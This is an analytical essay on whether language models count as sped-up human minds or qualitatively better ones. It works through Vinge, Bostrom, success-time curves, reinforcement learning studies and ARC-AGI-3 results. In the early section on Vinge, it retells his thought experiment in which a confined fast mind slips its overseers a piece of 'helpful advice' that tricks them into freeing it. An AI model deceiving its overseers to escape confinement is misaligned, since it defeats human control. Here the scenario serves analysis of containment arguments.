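# Do language models fit the distinction between faster minds and better minds?

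## What a faster mind and a better mind are, and how to tell them apart

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, describes two ways a mind could surpass the human mind, called weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but thinks much faster. A strongly superhuman mind surpasses humans in more than speed, so a person with plenty of extra time would still not catch up. Vinge was writing about machines that nobody had yet built.

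People now apply the distinction to language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to solve tasks and follow instructions. Language models produce text far faster than people write it, many copies can run at once, and they cover more fields than any one person knows. They also fail at some things that people do easily. Some observers consider them human-level minds running at high speed, some consider them quick but lesser minds, and some consider them minds that are already better in certain fields. Others think that neither of the 1993 labels fits. Judging between these views requires definitions precise enough to test.

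### A prisoner and a dog

Vinge drew the distinction in a parenthesis while arguing that a machine with greater-than-human intelligence could not be physically confined. He expected technology to create such intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He then asked whether anyone could prevent or contain it. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that if the machine were held inside rules or physical barriers, people could examine its results and use them safely. In reply, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to masters outside, who think a million times slower. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely hit on some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

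At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. The prisoner has an ordinary human mind and wins through speed alone, having spent months on the next message while the masters have barely begun to consider the last one. Vinge called this fast-thinking form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity".

Vinge defined strong superhumanity mostly by exclusion, as more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". To suggest what else it might involve, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and questioned whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

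Vinge also made two guesses which imply that more time eventually stops helping a mind of fixed capacity. He guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Later in the paper, he remarked that a mind that stays at the same capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a speedup of a million to one, the prisoner would get through those years in about a day. The two guesses do not agree closely, and both rest only on intuition.

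Near the end of the paper, Vinge returned to strong superhumanity and described what he called its essential features. Strongly superhuman entities would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and the size of a self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought these features stranger than any increase in problem-solving, because human ideas of ethics assume separate, stable selves that communicate at low bandwidth.

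These features pick out a different class of minds than the dog example does. The dog example is about which insights a mind can reach, however long it runs, while the features are about how a mind is put together and where it ends. A system could have some of the features and still solve nothing that a competent person could not. This could well be true of language models, since anyone who holds a model's weights can copy it. From here on, "better mind" means a mind that can reach more insights, as in the dog example, because that is the meaning we can test.

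### Three forms of superintelligence

Two decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction differently. His *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the word for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, and distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and microprocessors run some ten million times faster, which makes large speed-ups conceivable.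 But we can't work out the speed of any particular mind from that gap alone, because it also depends on how many elementary steps each thought takes.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom wrote that increasing the world's population by half would not be enough to produce one. His example of something that would is "MegaEarth", a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one scientist of Einstein's rank appears for every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

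Bostrom defined a quality superintelligence as a mind "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admitted that the idea is murky, because nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so he compared ordinary human minds with minds that lack some human abilities. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and chimpanzees do not acquire complex language even with intensive human training. So neither computing power nor training explains what people can do and other animals cannot. Bostrom also considered people with narrow deficits, such as those with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. Such cases suggest that ordinary abilities depend on specialised circuitry, and that there may be other abilities for which no human has the circuitry.

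Later paraphrases have loosened these definitions in ways that matter for language models. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a quality superintelligence as able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do. But the book sets a minimum speed, and its general definition of superintelligence requires superiority across many domains. A program that could do one task that no human can, but was otherwise less capable than a schoolchild, might fit Grace's description but would not fit Bostrom's. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes a system that can do "what a typical human mind can do", whereas the book's wording is "all that a human intellect can do". Because of the word "all",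 a system that lacks even one human ability does not qualify under the book's definition.

Bostrom compared the three forms of superintelligence by their reach. A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is. Its indirect reach also includes the problems it could solve after building something more capable. Any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so their indirect reaches are equal. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build any form of superintelligence, though it would take longer.

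Speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in which problems they can solve directly, but Bostrom doubted that these differences give a definite ranking. Other things equal, a speed superintelligence does best at tasks that require a long series of steps done in order. A collective does best at tasks that need many kinds of skill, or that split into parts members can solve and check separately. It struggles when the parts all depend on one another, because nobody can confirm one step before the rest are in place. Bostrom ranked quality superintelligence highest "in some vague sense", since it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two. Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, for example, and Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hack writers could have matched it.

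Grace was less convinced that collectives are a separate form. A collective can only divide up work that is divisible, it has to spend effort on communication between its members, and it cannot produce a single unit as quick as a comparable fast mind. She inferred that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. She considered variety as a possible exception, since a group has many kinds of knowledge and many approaches, but she thought one fast system could try different approaches in turn. This is doubtful for an emulation of one human brain, which could only try approaches that person would think of.

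*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is no different from superintelligence, because an AGI could accomplish all three of Bostrom's forms. The inference holds for indirect reach but not direct reach. Knowing that a system could one day become much faster, more numerous or cleverer doesn't tell us which problems it can solve now, which is what people who classify existing systems need to know.

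The standard for superintelligence has changed in recent usage. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities, describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. By that standard, Vinge's prisoner would have to outperform a large organisation to count as superintelligent.

### What a language model does

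A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model uses a neural network to process tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software selects one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run passes through the same stack of layers, which number from a few dozen to a little over a hundred in large models with public designs. The model therefore has the same limited number of consecutive steps to compute each token, whether the question is hard or easy.

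A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it produces becomes input to the next pass, so a calculation too deep for one pass can be spread over thousands. Current models often reason this way at length before they reply. Brains face a loosely similar constraint. Bostrom estimated that anything a person does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. A layer and a neural step are very different amounts of work, so these figures can't be used to rank models against brains, but both need more time to carry out more steps in sequence.

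Training has two main stages. In the first, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The model learns to imitate this text, which is why it knows about so many subjects and writes like a person. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic checker scores the attempts. Developers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. A checker that scores only the final answer gives the same score whether or not a human would have reached it that way, so this stage can in principle move a model away from human methods and past human results.

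The finished weights are a file that an operator can load on many machines, and each running instance is a copy. What one copy works out during a conversation stays there unless it passes text to another copy or the developers train on a record of the conversation. Bostrom imagined closer contact, with a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each had what any other had learned in the past hour. A model is called an agent when developers put it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a way to run programs, so that it can carry out a task of many steps.

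### Success-time curves

Plotting success against time makes "faster" and "better" testable. For a given solver and task, the success-time curve p(t) shows the probability that the solver has completed the task by time t. The curve never falls, since a finished task stays finished, and the level where it flattens is the solver's ceiling on that task. Grace proposed something close to this when she suggested drawing, for each task, how performance rises with added speed, numbers or quality. In her example of finding a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side do only slightly better than one.

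If H(t) is the human curve, then a mind that is the same as a human's but k times faster has the curve H(kt), because by time t it has accomplished whatever a human accomplishes by time kt. This is the human curve compressed horizontally by a factor of k, with the same ceiling.

Suppose a skilled person has an 80% chance of completing a certain task within 8 hours. A mind 50 times faster has the same chance within 9.6 minutes. A third system works just as quickly as the faster mind but never has more than a 40% chance of success, however long it runs. Faster hardware would only bring it to 40% sooner. The table fills in the example with invented figures and adds a better mind that is no faster than a person at reaching the chances of success that people reach easily.

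| Solver | Time to 20% | Time to 40% | Time to 80% | Time to 90% | Time to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 8 hours | 40 hours | never |
| Same mind, 50 times faster | 1.2 minutes | 3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 48 minutes | never |
| Lesser mind, quick | 1 minute | 10 minutes | never | never | never |
| Better mind, human pace | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | 20 hours |

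For the faster mind, the human time divided by the machine time is 50 in every column where both have an entry. Calling a mind "faster" means that this ratio is constant, which a single data point cannot establish. A system that beats a person fifty-fold on the easy part of a task and five-fold on the hard part is not a human mind running at a fixed multiple of its usual speed. For the better mind, the ratio starts at 1, rises to more than 3 at the 90% level, and has no value at 95%, which the human never reaches. Computer scientists know the same contrast from algorithms. Making a program run 10% faster shortens every job in proportion, while giving it a better method can leave most jobs taking as long as before and make a few infeasible ones routine.

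"Never" is only useful with a time limit. Let T be the longest time people could in practice spend on the task, which is a working life for one person and perhaps some decades for a research field. A mind is better than humans at the task if its highest chance of success within T is above the highest that humans reach within T, and lesser if it is below. Comparing the two at one short deadline can mislead, because their curves may cross. In the example, the quick lesser mind has a 40% chance of success after ten minutes, while the person is still well below 20%. After a full working day, the person has reached 80% and the machine is still at 40%.

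A flat 40% success rate also has to be a limit that retries can't raise. If the system fails at random, each attempt has a 40% chance of success, and five independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. If it can also recognise a correct answer, it can keep trying until it finds one, so its curve isn't flat once retries are included. But the 40% may instead be an average over many tasks of one kind, where the system always solves the same two-fifths and always fails at the rest, so retries don't help. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem gives the same score in both cases, but only the second is evidence of a lesser mind.

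Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished these two quantities. A pure speed test consists of items so easy that everyone would eventually get them right, and the score is how many a person finishes before time runs out. A pure power test has items of rising difficulty and ample time, and the score depends on how hard an item the person can solve. A speed test would estimate the factor k, and a power test would estimate the ceiling. Most real examinations mix the two, which is harmless when the candidates are all people working at broadly similar speeds, but less so when one candidate answers in seconds. The best-known measure of agents, the time horizon, differs from both kinds of test. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent can complete with a fixed probability, usually 50%.

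### Whether quality is only speed

An old result in the theory of computation threatens this distinction. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. If the better mind is a program, or if a program could simulate it, then a person with unlimited time could execute that program and reach every answer the better mind reaches. The bottom row of the table would then differ from the top one only in its timings, and strong superhumanity would be the same as weak superhumanity.

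The reply is to put the time limit back, because simulating a language model by hand would take far too long. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second, without sleep, would finish the first token after more than 6,000 years. Even a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the outside world would need over two days of outside time per token, and an answer may run to thousands of tokens. This time limit is what "in practice" means in Grace's paraphrase and "for all practical purposes" means in Bostrom's sentence about reach. Hand simulation raises the human curve only at values of T far beyond what people could spend.

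People miscopy figures when they work by hand, and over billions of steps some errors are certain. Checking every step several times would catch nearly all of them but would take even more time. *Human ≠ AGI* states that humans cannot emulate some computer algorithms, while computers can run any algorithm a human uses. The first claim is true in practice but doubtful if we ignore practical limits.

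A second reply is that someone who executes the better mind's program by hand must first have the program. Finding the right procedure is harder than following it, and is most of what people mean by intelligence, so a person who is given the finished program has been given the hard part. Without it, a sped-up human would have to discover a better way of thinking by human means. That would be indirect reach, which nobody disputes a sped-up human has.

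So quality does not reduce to speed within the limits that matter. But the objection does show that the boundary between faster and better depends on T and on the tools people have. A proof that was out of reach for a mathematician with a pencil may be in reach for one with a computer. Vinge's dog is also a weaker guide than he took it to be. A person can use extra time to follow written instructions for an arbitrary procedure and a dog cannot, so the dog's failure to benefit from a thousand years is not evidence that a person would fail in the same way. Humans may still stand below some possible minds as dogs stand below humans.

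### What the distinction takes for granted

The definition of weak superhumanity starts from a human-equivalent mind. A working brain emulation would meet this condition because it copies a human mind and changes only its speed. A language model gets its abilities from predicting text and then from being trained to score higher, and nothing in that process guarantees that its curve of performance against time on any task is the human curve sped up. That has to be measured for each task against a stated human baseline. An average adult, a specialist and a large organisation have different curves, so a system can be a better mind than an average adult but a lesser mind than a specialist.

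The words "better" and "lesser" also suggest a single scale of quality, but a success-time curve describes performance on only one task. If a system's ceiling is above the human one on some tasks and below it on others, the curves don't establish which is better overall unless somebody decides how to weight the tasks. Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, criticised Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a single line from small animals to geniuses and beyond. The criticism applies more to the drawing than to the argument, because Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence rests on separate talents that a mind can have or lack, such as recognising tunes. If talents are separate in that way, a machine might have several that no human has and lack several that every human has. Comparing people with dogs hides this problem, because people do better on nearly every intellectual task one would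 think to set.

Finally, speed has to be separable from quality, and researchers have often treated it that way. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, set out to separate a runaway growth in speed from a runaway growth in intelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes to make an AGI safer by restricting its memory, clock speed and other resources, but concedes that a machine held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. The separation is clean for an emulation but less so for a language model, because the model thinks by producing tokens, and faster hardware lets it produce more of them before a deadline. An operator can use the extra speed to get the same answer sooner, to run a longer chain of reasoning, or to make several attempts and check them at the end. The longer chain may solve a problem that the shorter one would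 have missed, and the faster machine then looks like a better mind to an observer who sees only the answer and the time it took.

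## The view that language models are human-level minds run fast

A language model that wrote about as well as a competent person, but hundreds of times faster, would come close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. The argument for expecting this starts from how developers train models, and it does not require a model to contain anything like a copied human mind. A system that learns by imitating human writing should come to write about as well as people do and then improve much more slowly, while faster chips and more copies keep increasing the amount of work it does.

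### Why imitation should level off

The imitation argument gives a reason to doubt that language models will pass the human level without slowing down, though machines often do. Chess programs, for example, improved steadily through the levels of club players and grandmasters and then past the world champion. Many people expect the same of language models, which have become good at writing poems and explaining physics within a few years.

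In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue each text the way its writer did. Its target is the distribution of human writing, meaning every continuation people might have written for a given opening, with its probability. Models miss this target because only a limited amount of text exists and a network of limited size cannot capture everything in it. More text and bigger networks bring a model closer to the target, so its answers improve quickly while the gap is wide and only slightly once it is small. A good prompt may get a model to write like the best human authors, but the target contains nothing better. On this argument, it is a mistake to extrapolate the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

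If the argument is right, progress should slow, though another method could later restore the earlier trend. A model could also be broader than any one person, but some person could still have written each of its answers.

Human-level answers could change the world if they were cheap and fast enough. In mid-2023, GPT-4 cost roughly ten cents per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A person typing 75 words a minute would take ten minutes to write that much, so GPT-4 cost around 60 cents per hour of human typing, perhaps a twentieth of the minimum wage in rich countries. Defenders of the view compare such models to a huge workforce of experts who work very fast for almost nothing but are all slightly drunk. Such a workforce would matter most in fields where demand grows a lot as prices fall, such as professional advice, software and above all research. This would be a loose version of Bostrom's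 speed superintelligence, since its effect would come from speed and volume, while the work on each task stayed at human level.

### Scaffolding and finetuning

The same argument allows two routes past the ceiling. The first is scaffolding, the software around a model that controls its input and how its output is used. Scaffolding can split a problem into stages, give each stage to a separate copy of the model, run programs, or collect several answers and choose the most common one. People's considered answers are usually better than their first thoughts, and a model can do a lot of thinking in little time. If its first answers are near human level, its considered ones could be better than any person's.

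A model that only reflects for longer may get no further than a group of people working slowly and carefully. But scaffolding has no fixed limit in principle, because it could lead a model through the steps of any program, just as a patient person could execute one by hand. In practice, the cost of running the model limits how far this can go. Developers can also train a new model on the old one's considered answers, so that its first answers are as good as those, and then repeat the process.

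Finetuning, the other route, is further training that adjusts a model's weights so that it scores higher on some measure of success. How much it can improve the model depends on how quickly and cheaply developers can measure success. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from who won, but each attempt to found a profitable company takes years and produces one result. The imitation argument therefore always had an exception for tasks with a clear score. In 2023 its defenders expected the exception to cover a few skills at first, and research and running organisations much later.

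### Learning from authors who do not exist

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023) applies the imitation argument to runaway growth in intelligence ("FOOM" in slang). The post treats a language model as a simulator of the people who wrote its training text. A larger model simulates them more accurately, but a perfect simulation of an average person is only as clever as that person. Nobody with an IQ of 1,000 has written any text, so even a model with the capacity to simulate such a mind would not do so. It would learn to write, in a single pass, the kind of encyclopedia article or scientific paper that takes a group of people many drafts. The post calls this ability superhuman, and it is almost purely weak superhumanity.

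The post argues that developers could push a model only so far beyond its examples. We can easily predict that a cleverer person would solve the same problems faster and more reliably, but it is much harder to predict which problems that have defeated everyone so far that person would solve, or what a society of such people would build on one another's work. The post sets a generous limit for extrapolation at an IQ of about 240. Beyond that, it argues, models at the new level would have to write at least another internet's worth of text for their successors to learn from.

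The computation needed for that text grows quickly. Suppose a mind *k* times as capable needs a model *k* times as large, which in turn needs *k* times as much training text. Each word also takes *k* times as much computation, so the text takes *k*² times as much in total. For a step from 100 to 240, *k* is 2.4 and the computation rises almost sixfold. If available computing power grows only *k*-fold over the same step, each generation takes *k* times as long as the last. If the first step took one year, the second would take 2.4 years and the third nearly six.

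These figures are too unreliable to use as a forecast. IQ ranks people within a population, so a score of 240 does not represent 2.4 times the ability of a score of 100. The post therefore has to define its higher scores by the computation a simulation would need. Its author also admits choosing one of the growth rates because it gave an interesting result. The premise relevant here is that a model needs text by smarter writers to become smarter. In a postscript, the author exempts mathematics, simulated physical tasks and perhaps coding, where automatic checks can quickly verify answers, and suggests that AI mathematicians might become far superhuman long before AI scientists do.

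A broader argument would rule out better minds of any kind. Its defenders say that intelligence consists of a fixed set of basic ways to deal with missing information, scarce resources and conflicting aims, and that extra speed or memory only lets a mind apply them on a larger scale. But even if that set were complete, minds that share it could still differ in what they can achieve in any practical amount of time, as programs built from the same elementary steps do. Defenders also doubt that a result counts as intelligent if no human could ever follow it. But a student can learn in a week what mathematicians took centuries to discover, so a better mind could be far better than people at discovery and still explain its results to them.

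### When predicting is harder than writing

The imitation argument assumes that the writers' ability limits the model's. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejects this assumption. He points out that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a line by picking two primes and multiplying them. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is impractical for large numbers. The results section of a scientific paper is also harder to predict than to write. Its writer records what happened, but predicting the results would require knowing how that part of nature works.

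*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) uses a medical example to make the same point. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that nobody understands. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A model predicting the word "fever" can guess it because coughs and fevers often appear together, but it can do better by working out how the disease develops.

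The training formula favours the second approach. For each token, the loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "fever" a probability of 30%, the loss is about 1.7 bits when the word appears. If a better understanding of the disease raised that probability to 90%, the loss would be about 0.15 bits. The formula doesn't depend on what the doctors knew, so training still rewards a better theory of the disease after the model's theory has surpassed theirs. A model can also outdo its sources in a simpler way. If every doctor makes occasional mistakes but in different places, the most probable continuation is usually the correct one, and a model that always picks it makes fewer errors than any of the doctors.

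It may also be wrong to infer what kind of mind a model has from the task it was trained on. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) draws on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when a prediction is wrong. If the theory is right, people also learned to reason by training on a prediction task.

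Critics of Yudkowsky mostly accept that perfect prediction would take superhuman intelligence, but they doubt that this tells us much about real models. If a rock-paper-scissors player could see the opponent's move in advance, but only in a strong cipher, perfect play would require breaking the cipher. A program trained on this game would probably keep winning only a third of the time. A language model has limited text, a limited number of weights and limited computation for each token, and training uses these where they most reduce prediction error. Learning common phrases reduces that error far more often than learning to predict a rare list of primes. Yudkowsky mentioned that GPT-4 has perhaps 200 consecutive steps in which to predict words that people spent hours or days choosing. He meant this to show how hard the task is, but it is also a reason to expect models to fail at it.

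A model that knows more than the people who wrote its training text may still write no better than they did. When it continues a note by a baffled doctor, the most accurate prediction is that the doctor stays baffled. A comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* observes that people use "GPT" for two different things, and quotes an earlier essay, *Simulators*, on how a predictor generates text by repeatedly sampling from what it has learned. Training rewards accurate predictions, but users see only the sampled text. Human ability could therefore still limit what a model writes after it has stopped limiting what the model learns, until a better prompt or more training draws the knowledge out.

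The objection is strongest for text that records events, such as case histories and experimental results, because the facts in it don't depend on the writer's understanding. It is weaker for text that records reasoning, because that text mostly contains arguments that people were able to construct, and copying their steps is often the easiest way for a model to predict the next one.

### What reinforcement learning changes

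A reviewer commenting under Yudkowsky's essay wrote that what pure text prediction could achieve was no longer a practical question by 2024, because developers had added other kinds of training. The most important of these for this argument is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests.

Because the checker doesn't assess how a model reached its answer, this training doesn't use human writing as the target on such tasks, and it doesn't need a library written by smarter authors. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The training set was tiny compared with the hypothetical new internet described in *LLMs May Find It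 Hard to FOOM*, but the gain was in one field rather than in general ability.

But a different training target does not necessarily raise the limit of what a model can do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the same models after it. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also read solutions to the hardest problems, and they found sound reasoning for most of the ones the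 base models had solved. They concluded that the trained models' abilities are "bounded by the base model".

The trained model reaches its maximum success rate in fewer attempts than the base model, but that maximum is no higher than the base model's and sometimes lower. On this evidence, the method that was supposed to take models past the limits of imitation mostly produces a faster version of the same mind. But the comparison doesn't show how that maximum compares with human ability. A base model given hundreds of attempts may already solve problems that most people never would.

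The likely cause is that when a model fails a problem on every attempt, every attempt scores 0 and the training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems which most need new patterns of reasoning provide no signal. It sorts problems into those a model can solve, those it can barely solve after many attempts and those it never solves, and argues that a planned curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

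Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite conclusion in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. If a model gets each step of a problem right 30% of the time, and the steps succeed independently, it completes all five steps of a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, that figure rises to 17%. To test the idea, they invented systems of algebra that the models could not have seen before, trained the models only on single operations, and then gave them problems of two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96, and the models solved some problems that they could not solve before. Other skills got worse, because the training raises the average score without protecting every skill that contributes to it.

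The two groups disagree partly about how many attempts should count. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if 128 attempts all fail. But a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a five-step problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, a number that Yue and colleagues consider realistic, so on these problems the training can look like a speed-up. On a twenty-step problem, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need more than 28 billion attempts to expect one success, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed on more than a third of its attempts. Within any realistic time limit, the more reliable model is therefore a better mind at long problems, even if it has learned no new kind of step.

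To find where training makes the difference, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. The result suggests that the base model already had most of the ability and that training supplies a few well-placed decisions. Those decisions have large effects because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. A sampling method that made the base model favour its own most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on the AIME, so training did more than strengthen the model's existing preferences. The researchers say it is still an open question whether this training teaches new abilities.

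All these experiments used small models. Commercial systems are much larger, and their results are harder to reconcile with a ceiling at the level of good human authors. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes, for example, how an AI system made progress on the unit distance problem in research mathematics by using an idea from another subfield.

### What is left of the ceiling

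The limit on computation per token still stands, but it matters less than it did. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model's AIME answers were twice as long as the base model's, at about 6,500 tokens against 3,200. The trained model also wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer, while the base model hardly ever did. The trained model has learned to do some of the reflecting that scaffolding was meant to organise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these behaviours as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning, although earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found backtracking and checking in base models too. Imitation therefore still provides the starting point and determines which solutions a model is likely to try first.

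The argument also largely applies to tasks where no program can check the answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found that training on checkable tasks improved reasoning, but that its benefits for open-ended conversation levelled off far below those of training on human preferences. Preference training is also limited, because its score comes from a model that predicts what people like. It can train a system to write better answers than people can, but it cannot reliably reward an answer whose merits people cannot recognise.

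David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, accept the premise about imitation. Crouse (*Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025) quotes them as writing that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". To get past this limit, they propose agents that learn from the results of their own actions in the world. Sutton gave the example of a baby examining its toys, and said that models trained on human text still cannot generate new knowledge in this way (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is a narrow version of this, because a proof checker returns a result in seconds, while a new drug or company may take years to succeed or fail.

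The imitation argument supports only an upper limit on a model's abilities. To be weakly superhuman, a model must also be able to do everything a human mind can do, but a model that imitates human writing can be much less capable than the people who wrote it.

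## The view that language models are fast but lesser minds

Many sceptics think "weakly superhuman" overstates what language models can do, because the mind being sped up is not equivalent to a human one. On this view, a model's success rate levels off below the human ceiling however much time it has, so Vinge's dog would be a closer comparison than his prisoner. The sceptics disagree about which ability is missing, and models have recently passed some of the tests that had seemed to support the sceptics' case.

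### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. He thinks better text prediction will not give them one, because text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching things fall and pushing them over. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large model reads in training. He wants to build systems that predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

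LeCun has also argued that writing one token at a time is bound to go wrong. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 0.1%, that probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens. The formula assumes that a model can never correct a mistake, but models trained by reinforcement learning often do.

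Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, is more concerned with reliability. He argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others, so a fluent answer may still be wrong. When a person has solved a hard problem, we trust them to solve an easier one of the same kind, but we can't safely assume this of a model. Running an unreliable mind faster also produces more errors per hour that someone has to find.

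François Chollet separates skill from intelligence, which he defined in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, restates this definition. If one student passes an exam after ten practice papers and another needs ten million, they have the same skill, but the first is much better at learning. The paper argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and their answers can be checked exactly, while people can reason about subjects they know little about.

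A related argument is that machines need far more practice than people. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while driverless cars have needed millions. A language model without notes also starts each job with no memory of earlier ones. Defenders reply that models can pick up a new idea from a few examples in a prompt. Sceptics suspect that the models are mostly drawing on something they learned in training. Settling this requires testing models on tasks unlike anything in their training data.

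### The ARC games

Chollet designed the first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, to provide such tasks. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People take about 30 seconds per task, but AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Making models bigger did little to raise scores. Scores rose once models began to reason at length before answering, and frontier models have since nearly solved the test.

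Practice may have contributed to this. ARC Prize staff noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. They concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, until few new ones are unfamiliar.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and combine what they have learned as the levels get harder. The official scores come from private games that the designers deliberately made different from the public ones.

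A model that finishes a level in *a* moves, against a human baseline of *h* moves, scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops runs that take more than five times the baseline. Only moves count, so a model gains nothing by thinking quickly, which makes the games unusually good at separating a better mind from a faster one.

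ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The baseline *h* is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

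| Model | Date in 2026 | Test conditions | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Same for all models | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Same for all models | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Same for all models | 62.7% |
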